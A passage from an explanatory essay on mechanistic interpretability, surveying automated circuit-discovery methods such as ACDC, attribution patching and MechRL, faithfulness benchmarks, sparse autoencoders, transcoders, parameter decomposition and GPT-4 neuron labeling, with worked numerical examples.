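Software now does part of this preparation. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a library that can turn an ordinary dataset of questions and answers into pairs of contrasting prompts, for example by swapping one person's name for another or exchanging the subject and object of a sentence. Before the search, it also checks whether the model answers the questions correctly often enough and whether the two prompts in each pair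 have the same number of tokens. A person still has to supply the dataset and decide which behavior is worth explaining.

### Removing connections one at a time

Conmy's team called their main algorithm ACDC, for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It works backward from the output, as Wang and colleagues had done:

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompts and save all the activations. Start with the complete graph.
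2. Go to the output node and take the edges leading into it one by one.
3. For each edge, replace what it carries with the saved value from the contrasting prompt, and run the model on the original prompt.
4. Compare the resulting probabilities for the next token with those of the untouched model. If the mismatch has grown by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise put it back.
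5. Move to the next node toward the input and repeat, until no edges are left to test.

The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If *P*(*t*) is the full model's probability for token *t*, and *Q*(*t*) is the probability when only part of the graph runs normally, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of *P*(*t*) log(*P*(*t*)/*Q*(*t*)). It is zero when the two agree on every token and positive otherwise. If *G* is the full graph and *H* is what remains of it so far, ACDC drops the edge *e* when

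*D*(*G*, *H* without *e*) − *D*(*G*, *H*) < τ.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. ACDC treats the network like Simon's faulty safe, deciding on each edge separately and never returning to it. It therefore needs at most about 32,000 tests, even though there are 2³²⁴⁹¹ possible sets of edges. This works only if an edge's effect when tested is a good guide to whether it belongs in the circuit.

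On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 edges. All of them were in the circuit that researchers had found by hand, and they included all five of its component types. On the sentences about Mary and John, it kept nine attention heads, all among Wang and colleagues' 26. That run took eight minutes on a single A100 graphics processor, but runs that kept many more edges sometimes took several hours.

The nine heads did not include the two that push the output away from the right name. At a much lower threshold, ACDC found them, along with several heads that nobody had documented. When Conmy and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the difference between the two names' logits, ACDC did not find the two heads at any threshold. Removing a head that works against the right answer improves the score, so an algorithm that keeps only the heads whose removal lowers the score will always remove it.

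Conmy's team judged ACDC mainly by whether it recovered circuits that people had already found. This is a reasonable start, but the human circuits contain mistakes. The researchers who studied the Python documentation model had no software for testing individual edges, so parts of their circuit were guesses. They later added another head because it improved performance. ACDC also found that head and showed for the first time where it was connected. A naive comparison with the original human circuit would have counted the head as an error.

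### Estimating every connection at once

Tens of thousands of runs are practical for GPT-2 small, but larger models have more edges and each run takes more compute. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) avoided most of these runs by estimating the effects of patching. They built on attribution patching, which Neel Nanda had introduced for this purpose.

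The estimate uses a gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when an activation changes slightly. Training a network already requires computing gradients for every part of it in one backward pass, so they are cheap to get. Suppose an edge carries *z* on the original prompt and *z*′ on the contrasting prompt, and *g* is the gradient of the score at the place where the edge delivers its value. Then

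estimated effect of patching the edge = (*z*′ − *z*) × *g*.

If *z* is 2, *z*′ is 5 and *g* is −0.4, patching should lower the score by about 1.2. Real activations are lists of numbers, so the computer multiplies each entry's change by its gradient and adds up the results. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every edge in the graph. In this method, called edge attribution patching (EAP), the researcher then keeps the edges with the largest estimates, whether positive or negative.

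Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks with known circuits. EAP recovered the circuits better on two of them, even though it estimated the effects of patching poorly. On the Python documentation task, its estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in the true effects (*R*² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice the true size. Perhaps a rough ranking is good enough when most edges hardly matter, or the circuits humans identified may be too imprecise a standard to reveal the difference. Syed and colleagues got better results by running EAP first and then ACDC on what remained.

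EAP's estimate can be wrong where the score has leveled off. Suppose the score is min(*z*, 1), so it rises with the activation *z* until *z* reaches 1 and then stays level. If *z* is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting prompt, patching this edge would lower the score from 1 to 0. But the gradient *g* is 0 at *z* = 2, so EAP estimates that patching would have no effect.

Hanna and colleagues fix this with integrated gradients, an existing technique for finding which words in a prompt matter most. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the contrasting prompt and the original one. In this example, five points would be 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0.4 = −0.8. The true value is −1, and more points would bring the estimate closer. In practice,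 they blend the numerical representations of the two prompts and run the model on each blend, so the same five steps produce estimates for every edge.

Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP-IG reproduced the model's behavior at least as well as circuits from EAP. The gap was largest on a task about matching verbs to subjects, where EAP's circuits were useless until they contained 1,000 edges, because EAP had given a low score to the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, which nearly everything depends on. EAP-IG ranked the few dozen most important edges better than EAP did, though its estimates for individual edges were not consistently more accurate. On the sentences about Mary and John, with the difference in logits as the score, both methods recovered only about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits built from real patching quickly passed 80%.

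### When either of two paths will do

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when the main ones stop working. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer to show what this does to a search. Two heads send *x* and *y* to an MLP layer, which computes

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*).

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. On the original prompt, both heads send 1, and patching a head sets its value to 0.

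| *x* | *y* | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either head is enough by itself, so a correct account of the mechanism has to mention both. Suppose ACDC tests *x* first. The output stays at 1, so ACDC removes *x* permanently. When it then tests *y*, the output falls to 0, so it keeps *y*. If it had started with *y*, it would have kept *x* instead. The circuit therefore contains only the head tested last, with no sign of the other.

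A plain gradient does worse. With both heads on, 1 − *x* − *y* is −1, well inside the range where ReLU is flat. Small changes to either head don't affect the output, so both gradients are zero and both heads look irrelevant. A gradient-based pruning method that Conmy's team tried missed both. More exact measurements wouldn't help, because patching either head alone in the intact model has no effect.

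Integrated gradients should do better here. If both heads fade from 1 to 0 together as the prompts blend, the five sampled values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so each head gets an estimate of −0.4 and both stay in the circuit. But in a real network, a main path and its backup may not fade together.

Another remedy is to start with both heads off and switch them on one at a time. Either head alone then restores the output, so the search finds both. But this reversed search would overlook two heads that work only in combination, because switching on just one would do nothing. Any method that tests parts one at a time will have trouble with some arrangement of parts, because near-decomposability fails there and testing a single part doesn't reveal its role.

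### The methods in 2025 and 2026

Until 2025, most research groups tested their algorithms on their own tasks and by their own standards. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) gives everyone the same prompts, contrasting prompts and scoring methods. Its four circuit-finding tasks are the sentences about Mary and John, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which is small compared with the leading commercial models.

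Mueller and colleagues measure a circuit's faithfulness as

*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

where *m* is the difference between the logits of the right answer and of the contrasting prompt's answer, *N* is the full model, *C* is the circuit and ∅ is the model with every component patched. A circuit that behaves like the full model scores 1, and one that achieves nothing scores 0. Since larger circuits usually score higher, the benchmark asks each method for circuits of many sizes, from a thousandth of the edges upward, and plots *f* against size. One summary is the area under this curve. The other is the area between the curve and the line *f* = 1, so that zero is a perfect result.

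The two summaries favor different circuits. A circuit can score well above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the right answer. On the Mary and John sentences in one of Google's Gemma models, the area under EAP-IG's curve was 3.20, so its circuits typically preferred the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did. Such circuits are useful to someone looking for the parts that help with a task, but they distort how the full model works, and the second summary penalizes that distortion.

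EAP-IG had the best average on both summaries. On the second, it scored between 0.00 and 0.22 across all combinations of model and task, while random circuits scored around 0.7. Exact patching of every edge was too slow for the larger models, and it wasn't always better where it could run. On the Mary and John sentences, exact patching scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in a small Qwen model, where EAP-IG scored 0.02. This may be partly because Mueller's team had to use fewer examples for exact patching. They also note that exact patching measures each edge separately and may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once, which is the same problem that backup paths cause.

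*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later three-team competition based on the benchmark. One team averaged the scores from several methods. Another discarded edges that EAP-IG scored as positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another. Both approaches improved on some of the benchmark's original results, though the second did much worse than EAP-IG on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 (0.45 against 0.14).

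Other papers try to improve the gradient calculation. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) each replace the ordinary calculation and test the replacement on MIB. The second reports that its version works well for connections between whole heads and layers in Llama 3.1. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for the curvature that a straight-line estimate ignores.

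All these methods start from scratch for each new behavior. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) asks whether a program can learn to find circuits in general. The program is trained with reinforcement learning, so it learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. EAP-IG first reduces GPT-2 small's graph to 3,000 candidate edges. At each step the program can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 of them, cut all the edges leaving one component, or stop. It is rewarded for making the circuit smaller and heavily penalized if faithfulness falls below a target.

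Khadka trained one such program, or policy, on twelve behaviors, which were four versions each of three: the Mary and John sentences, Greater-Than and Python documentation. The policy was then applied to seven other behaviors without further training. These included completing acronyms and solving simple syllogisms, which makes the transfer more impressive. For six of the seven, earlier researchers had named specific components, and the policy's circuits contained most or all of them, such as 11 of 12 for matching verbs to subjects. Faithfulness was uneven, at 0.997 on gendered pronouns but 0.826 on one of the syllogisms. Brief extra training on that syllogism raised the figure to 0.92 and reduced the circuit from 1,175 edges to 290.

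The policy also learned to do more than copy EAP-IG's ranking. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept would have been left out of a circuit of the same size built from EAP-IG's top-scoring edges. Deleting those edges made the circuit less faithful for nine of ten behaviors.

Still, ACDC usually found smaller circuits. The table gives the number of edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of at least 0.9 on four of Khadka's ten behaviors. For gendered pronouns and the syllogism, the policy had received the extra training.

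| Behavior | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John sentences | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Greater-Than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Gendered pronouns | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Syllogism with opposites | 155 | 2,000 | 700 |

ACDC ran the model between about 3,400 and 20,000 times per behavior, while the trained policy ran it about 2,500 times. But training the policy took some 600,000 runs, and each period of extra training took another 40,000. On these figures, even without the extra training, the policy would have to handle roughly a hundred behaviors before it used fewer runs in total than ACDC. Khadka doesn't claim that the policy reduces the total, and presents the result as evidence that a program can learn to find circuits. The initial cut to 3,000 edges also limits what the policy can find. Khadka left out induction, in which the model continues a repeated pattern, because its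 circuit in GPT-2 small needed about 16,000 candidate edges.

### Is a faithful circuit the right one?

To test a circuit, an experimenter replaces the values of all the components outside it with values from a contrasting prompt, their average values, or zeros. The result can depend heavily on this choice. Seth and colleagues used EAP-IG to find a circuit for the Mary and John sentences in the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The circuit recovered all of the model's performance when the rest of the model carried values from the contrasting prompts, but only 24% when they set the rest to zero.

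The type of replacement is one of six choices that *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) identifies. Others include whether to replace nodes or edges, and whether to do so at every token or only some. The seven earlier studies it compares all made different sets of choices, so a score of 90% in one doesn't mean the same as 90% in another. Seth's team cite its more worrying finding that changing the replacement can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

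One could argue that the 100% and 24% scores are both correct because they measure different things. When the replacement values come from a contrasting prompt about other people, the components outside the circuit still supply everything the two prompts have in common, including the grammar, so the circuit has to account only for the choice of name. Replacing those components' values with zeros removes the grammar too, and leaves the network in a state it would never reach by itself. The scores themselves give me no reason to prefer one measurement, and neither replacement is better in every case.

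On two small networks that a compiler had built from known programs, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but failed when it replaced them with activations from contrasting prompts.

Quite different circuits can pass even when the method of testing is the same. The table above has three circuits for the Mary and John sentences, with 211, 1,000 and 1,123 edges, and all of them reach 0.9. Size alone doesn't prove much, because a large circuit may contain a small one plus unnecessary edges. Seth's team have a stronger example from GPT-2 small, where they compared the fifteen top-ranked components from each of six methods with fifteen of the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. EAP and EAP-IG each found nine of these heads. CD-T, which tracks how much each component contributes to the output without using gradients, found none, and twelve of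 its top fifteen components were MLP layers. Yet its circuit recovered 89% of the model's performance with contrasting prompts and 100% with zeros.

This doesn't show that GPT-2 small has two separate mechanisms for the task. The circuits that Seth's team tested appear to have been larger than fifteen components, so CD-T's circuit may have included some of the known heads lower in its ranking. CD-T may also have found part of the mechanism that the hand-made circuit omits, since Wang and colleagues did not trace the MLP layers. But someone who had seen only CD-T's faithfulness scores and its top components would have given a very different explanation of how the model picks the name.

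Hanna and colleagues reply that although many circuits may be faithful, one that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique. This seems right in principle. In the example with two heads, the circuit containing only *y* is faithful, but completeness would require *x* as well. However, testing completeness takes a lot of computation, as Hanna and colleagues acknowledge, and Wang and colleagues' own circuit failed the hardest version of the test.

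Khadka uses a check that takes less computation: disable the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. If the behavior survives, something outside the circuit must be able to produce it. This check would expose the missing head in the small example, because *x* could still produce the behavior with *y* disabled. Khadka's circuits for the seven new behaviors passed, and random circuits of the same size failed to reproduce the behaviors. However, a circuit will also pass if it contains just one connection that everything depends on, such as the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, so two rival circuits that share this edge could both pass.

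Agreement between circuits is a poor substitute for these tests. Hanna's team compared a circuit for naming the category a word belongs to with a circuit for naming the country a capital belongs to. Their components overlapped by 0.58, where 1 means identical. The category circuit recovered 61% of the model's performance on capitals, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on categories. Getting similar circuits from repeated searches isn't enough either. When Seth's team reran EAP-IG on new samples of prompts, the circuits overlapped by 0.80 to 0.92, which shows that the method is consistent, but it could still miss the same backup path each time.

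### Where, for a behavior someone has named

These algorithms find things people did not expect, within the search space people give them. One group used ACDC to study how GPT-2 small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". Much of the circuit ran through the word "is", where an MLP layer in the middle of the network had more incoming connections than any other node. The word "is" doesn't indicate Dave's gender, so a person tracing the circuit by hand might well have looked elsewhere. But the group already knew that the model chooses the right pronoun, and had written the prompts to show it.

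That requirement is much harder to meet for a goal. Suppose a researcher wants to find the circuit that steers the cleaning robot, and compares rooms where the dock is on the left with rooms where it is on the right. In every pair, the window and the radiator move with the dock. An algorithm could find a small and perfectly faithful circuit for turning toward the wall where all three are, but it would be equally faithful whether the robot was seeking the dock, the light or the warmth.

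The circuit might still contain a clue. If the graph had a separate node labeled "heat sensor", and the algorithm kept the edges leading out of it, the researcher could learn about the radiator without having suspected it. But the nodes in a transformer's graph have labels such as "layer 9, head 6". ACDC, EAP-IG and MechRL can show that such a head matters for a behavior someone has already named. Somebody still has to work out what the head responds to, and whether a head was the right unit to look at.

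## Can a machine also choose what counts as a part?

An attention head counts as a part because the engineers who designed the transformer divided each attention layer into heads. Training can give one head several jobs and spread one job across several heads. The same is true of neurons, the units in an MLP layer that each compute one number.

Many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) shows one that is active at the beginnings and ends of sentences, but more strongly on any token in a sentence that contains capital letters or numbers. In the same paper, machine learning researchers rated how interpretable various units were from 0 to 100, and randomly chosen neurons averaged 33.

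The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent whether a shape is red or blue and whether it is a triangle or a square. It can use (1, 0) for red, (−1, 0) for blue, (0, 1) for triangle and (0, −1) for square, and add them, so that a red triangle becomes (1, 1). Four features fit into two numbers because no shape is both red and blue, or both a triangle and a square. A larger layer can represent far more features than it has neurons by using nearly perpendicular directions, as long as only a few features are active at once. These directions don't have to line up with the neurons, so one neuron often helps to represent many features.

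One function can also be spread over many components. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model in which one head attends mostly to the previous token. Someone going through the heads one by one would label it the "previous token head", but several other heads in the same layer also attend substantially to that token. A network that isn't nearly decomposable into heads might still be nearly decomposable into some other set of parts, and since 2023 researchers have increasingly used machines to search for such a set.

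### Learning a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It approximates each activation *x* as

*x̂* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *b*.

Each *v* is a direction of length 1 that stands for one feature. The directions and the constant *b* are the same for every input. The *f*s, which can't be negative, give the strength of each feature on this particular input, and most of them should be zero. Training minimizes

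|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty that reduces the number of active features. It sums their strengths instead of counting them because a count provides no usable gradient for training. A larger λ produces fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* strongest features for each input.

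Marks and colleagues gave each autoencoder 64 times as many features as there were numbers in the activation. They did not specify which properties of the text the features should represent, yet randomly chosen features averaged 53 in the ratings, compared with 33 for neurons.

The penalty can also produce the wrong parts. In the example with two neurons, suppose that all four combinations of color and shape are equally common and that the autoencoder has room for four features. One possible dictionary contains red, blue, triangle and square. It rebuilds the red triangle (1, 1) from "red" at strength 1 and "triangle" at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. Another dictionary has one feature for each combination. Its "red triangle" feature points along (0.71, 0.71) and rebuilds (1, 1) just as exactly at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favors the second dictionary, which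 doesn't have "red" and "triangle" as separate parts.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) ran essentially this experiment in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, and their autoencoders nearly always learned the combinations. They acknowledge that the combinations may be the more natural units if colors never occur without shapes, so they also tried data in which 75% of the examples had only one feature. By the arithmetic above, the separate dictionary does better once such examples exceed about 59%. The autoencoders found the separate features more often with this data, but still not reliably.

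*A is for Absorption* (2024) describes another problem, which arises when features form a hierarchy. Since every dog is an animal, an autoencoder can reduce the penalty by building the "animal" direction into its "dog" feature. The "animal" feature is then active on cats and horses but not on dogs. A researcher who trusted the label might conclude that the network does not represent dogs as animals.

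### Circuits made of features

The algorithms that search for circuits can use features as nodes instead of heads. Marks and colleagues did this in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, using integrated gradients to estimate each feature's effect. For matching verbs to subjects, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of the nodes are error terms, each of which combines everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct at one place in the network.

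Readable nodes are especially useful when the training data can't separate competing explanations, as with the robot that might be seeking the dock, the light or the warmth. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession only 62% of the time. The circuit behind those answers had 67 features. The team read passages that activated each feature and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including one for words associated with women. Disabling those 55 raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% and lowered the match with gender to 54%, close to chance.

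They did this without using any labeled biographies of male nurses or female professors. They had to recognize that gender was irrelevant, but the method didn't require them to suspect it beforehand. The method did require interpretable parts. When they tried the same procedure with neurons, they could interpret essentially none and gave up.

An autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain but not how the layer computed them. A transcoder is trained to imitate the computation by predicting an MLP layer's output from its input, using sparsely active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of several later MLP layers. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph showing which features were active on one prompt and how much each contributed to the others and to the answer.

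In 2025 Anthropic used attribution graphs to study how its model Claude Haiku answers two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Software supplied the features and connections, but people decided which features belonged together and what each group did. *ADAG* (2026) automates this step. It groups the nodes by their attribution patterns, then describes what each group responds to and what it promotes. For questions about capitals, the researchers set the number of groups at 64.

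A transcoder is a different function from the layer it replaces, so it can produce the right output in the wrong way. Bushnaq and colleagues trained sets of transcoders to reproduce their model's final predictions. When each transcoder received the original network's activations, as it had in training, the best set raised the prediction loss by only 0.18, from 2.71. When each transcoder instead received activations that depended on the earlier transcoders' outputs, the loss rose by about 3. Transcoders trained under the second condition did badly under the first. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors as well as to imitate the layers. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were less fragile.

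### Behaviors that nobody had specified

In all these cases, somebody had chosen the behavior to explain. Marks and colleagues also tried to leave that choice to the machine, adapting a method that Michaud and colleagues had published in 2023:

1. Run Pythia-70M on a large collection of text and keep the places where it predicts the next token correctly and with high confidence.
2. Discard the places where the same two tokens have already occurred together earlier in the passage, since the model may only be repeating them.
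3. Describe each remaining place by a long list of numbers from inside the model, such as its activations or the estimated effect of each feature on the prediction.
4. Group the places whose lists are similar.
5. Find a feature circuit for each group.

This produced thousands of groups of passages, with each passage paired with its next token. In group 382, the next token continues a numbered sequence, as when "Chapter 1", "Chapter 2" and "Chapter 3" lead to "Chapter 4". In group 475, the next token is "to", after phrases such as "They were excited" and "They asked us". The pipeline numbered the groups but did not name them. Marks and colleagues worked out what the passages in each of these two groups had in common and labeled the features in the two groups' circuits by hand. They put the rest of the circuits online without labels.

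Both groups contained more than one mechanism. For the numbered sequences, the model combines features that advance many different numbers and letters with narrower ones that detect a particular repeated item, such as a 3 that keeps following the same word. To predict "to", it uses one set of features for words like "excited", which "to" can follow directly, and another for objects like "us" that come in between. The pipeline found these behaviors without anyone specifying them in advance, though neither is surprising in itself.

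People's choices still limited what the pipeline could find. Because it kept only correct predictions, it excluded the model's characteristic mistakes. It also analyzed behavior one token at a time, which suits grammar better than anything like a goal. Marks and colleagues had no measure of how good the groups were, and they called this an important open problem.

Later researchers kept the idea of grouping cases by what happens inside the model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that without such grouping, two mechanisms can be mistaken for one. They tested Llama 3.1 on adding numbers and on remembering which object is in which box. A circuit found on addition alone had a faithfulness of −0.17 on boxes, and a circuit found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition, so the model appears to handle the two tasks differently.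 But when the researchers mixed the examples half and half, EAP-IG returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as the specialized circuits. Nobody could have told from those scores that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

The same problem can arise within a single task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as active and passive versions of a sentence, and found that each variant's circuit also worked for the other in only 43 pairs. They therefore group the examples by how much each edge matters before searching for circuits, and treat the groups as hypotheses about where the mechanisms differ. Since the examples come from a dataset built for a known task, this method is more likely to reveal an unexpected way of doing the task than an unexpected task.

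In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) bring back some of the openness of the earlier pipeline by not specifying a target output. They sample many continuations from a model and group them both by meaning and by the computation that produced them. Somebody still has to supply the text that the model continues.

### Splitting up the weights

Autoencoders and transcoders learn from a network's activations, while parameter decomposition splits up its weights. A weight matrix *W* turns an input *x* into an output *Wx*, and the method writes *W* as a sum of very simple pieces. Each piece has a direction *v* that it reads and a direction *u* that it writes:

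output of the piece = (*v* · *x*)*u*.

For example, if *v* is (1, 0) and *u* is (0, 3), the piece reads the first number in its input and writes three times that number into the second position of its output. An input of (2, 5) gives (0, 6). *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) treats each piece as a small mechanism of this kind, with a rule for when it takes part in the computation.

Bushnaq and colleagues call their version adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. The pieces, together with a small remainder, have to add up to the original weights. A second network learns to predict which pieces the model needs for each token, and training rewards solutions that need few pieces at a time and each piece only rarely. The model's predictions must also stay nearly the same when VPD removes the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly, in any combination. There are too many combinations to test,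 so training uses random ones and also searches for those that change the predictions most.

The requirement about combinations matters because pieces can cancel one another's effects. Suppose one piece raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that removed all the seemingly unneeded pieces together could discard both. Removing only one shifts the logit by 5, so VPD has to count both as needed. The requirement also prevents the method from creating a special piece for every input. Such pieces could reproduce the training examples perfectly without revealing anything about the network, but they would interfere with one another when VPD switched some of the others back on.

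Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces ended up in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. In the second attention layer, one piece responds to the word "it" and another to forms of verbs such as "to be", and together they detect phrases like "it is". None of the pieces they examined there belongs to a single head. A function that is spread across heads can also be concentrated in a few pieces. The attention to the previous token looked scattered across several heads, but it comes largely from one pair of pieces. Removing the interaction between the two destroys the attention to recent tokens in every head that had a moderate or strong amount of it.

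The decomposition is still rough. With only the pieces that VPD marks as needed, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8% to 12% of its training. The search for damaging combinations also succeeds if it runs long enough. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 40 after 320, so some supposedly unneeded pieces do matter in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should survive every such search, because a long enough one can exploit random noise in parts that barely contribute, but they expect much better robustness to be achievable. Their model is only about half the size of GPT-2 small.

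### Is there one true set of parts?

Early researchers on sparse autoencoders conjectured that a large enough dictionary would contain the features a network really uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain that this set of features would have to be unique and complete, and that each feature would have to be atomic, meaning that it doesn't consist of smaller ones.

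Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 small. A dictionary of 768 features was incomplete, because one of 1,536 contained 657 features with no close counterpart in it, including one for the phrase "make sure". Many features in a larger dictionary of 49,152 were compounds, like the red triangle. A second autoencoder, trained on that dictionary's feature directions, broke the feature for Albert Einstein down into science, famous people and German, among others. It explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown was partial.

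Changing just the random starting point of training can also change the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in a large dictionary for Llama 3 were shared across different starting points. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with smaller dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. A feature had on average a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

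The unstable features mostly respond to superficial patterns such as punctuation and word fragments, and removing them does little damage. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that these features cover much the same region of activation space in every run, even though the individual directions differ. Each run therefore seems to divide that region into different parts.

A feature isn't necessarily real just because it is easy to interpret. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which automatic methods produced plausible descriptions of features from transformers that had random weights and so had learned nothing.

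Parameter decomposition provides some of the best evidence that a network has a true set of parts, but also a reason to doubt it. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half the usual number to four times as many, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all the features available to them. One would expect a stable number if the network had a definite set of parts. But runs from different starting points found different pieces. On a scale where 1 means an identical direction, the closest matches between two runs averaged about 0.5 for the directions that the pieces read and write, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained in the ordinary way. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions, in which case two runs could disagree without either being wrong.

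Pluralists hold that different purposes call for different parts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice of part depends on what researchers want to explain. They recommend treating it as a hypothesis that evidence from neighboring levels can test. If a single neuron seems to explain a behavior, researchers can check whether the same computation also appears across the rest of the population. Leask and colleagues advise trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Removing a model's knowledge of Einstein may require the compound feature, while studying how the model represents scientists may require the components. Some researchers defend using ordinary neurons as parts, as the title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* indicates.

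I think the pluralists have the better argument so far, but their view doesn't make every decomposition acceptable. Transcoders that compensate for one another's errors give wrong predictions about the effect of changing one layer, whatever the investigator's purpose. The pluralist advice is also hard to follow when the purpose is to find a goal nobody has thought of, because investigators can't choose parts to suit a goal they don't know.

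### What people still supply

The table shows how the work is divided in each method.

| Method | What the machine learns | What people fix |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Feature directions and when each is active | The activations to study, the number of features and the penalty |
| Transcoder | Features that imitate a layer's computation | The layers to imitate, the number of features and how sparse they should be |
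| Parameter decomposition | Pieces of the weights and when each is needed | The form of a piece and the measure of simplicity |
| Unsupervised behavior discovery | Groups of cases that look similar inside the model | Which predictions to include and what counts as similar |

These methods largely avoid Hempel's objection about built-in concepts when it comes to the vocabulary's content. Nobody gave the autoencoders for Pythia-70M a concept of words associated with women, for example. But people still choose the vocabulary's form. They decide that parts are directions or simple pieces of a matrix, that the parts combine by addition, and that each one matters only some of the time.

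A part that is active on almost every input is penalized under that last assumption, but it can still be found. VPD marked the two pieces behind the previous-token behavior as needed on more than 96% of tokens. The text that people choose for training sets a firmer limit. If a network responds in a special way to a situation that never comes up in that text, an autoencoder has no examples from which to learn a feature for it.

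The parts a machine learns come without names. One feature had only a number, 22,029, in the machine's dictionary until somebody read the passages that activated it and recognized it as a feature for words associated with women.

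## Can language-model agents work out what the parts do?

A person can read the passages that activate one feature, but not those for the hundreds of thousands of neurons and features in a large network. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 do this reading. For each neuron in the largest version of GPT-2, they showed GPT-4 some passages with the neuron's activation on every token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. To score the description, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations without seeing the real values, then compared the two.

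This method, one-shot labeling, produced descriptions for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 of the descriptions, or roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

Even a high score shows only that the description predicts when the neuron is active. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on periods, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might help to count sentences. The label "responds to periods" would fit both. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's labels by both observing the neurons and intervening on them. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal effect that the labels implied.

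GPT-4 could only use the passages it was given. Its descriptions scored higher when Bills and colleagues asked it to suggest possible counterexamples, measured the neuron's response to them, and had GPT-4 revise its description. They hoped that models would eventually form and test hypotheses of any kind, as human researchers do.

### Letting the model design the experiments

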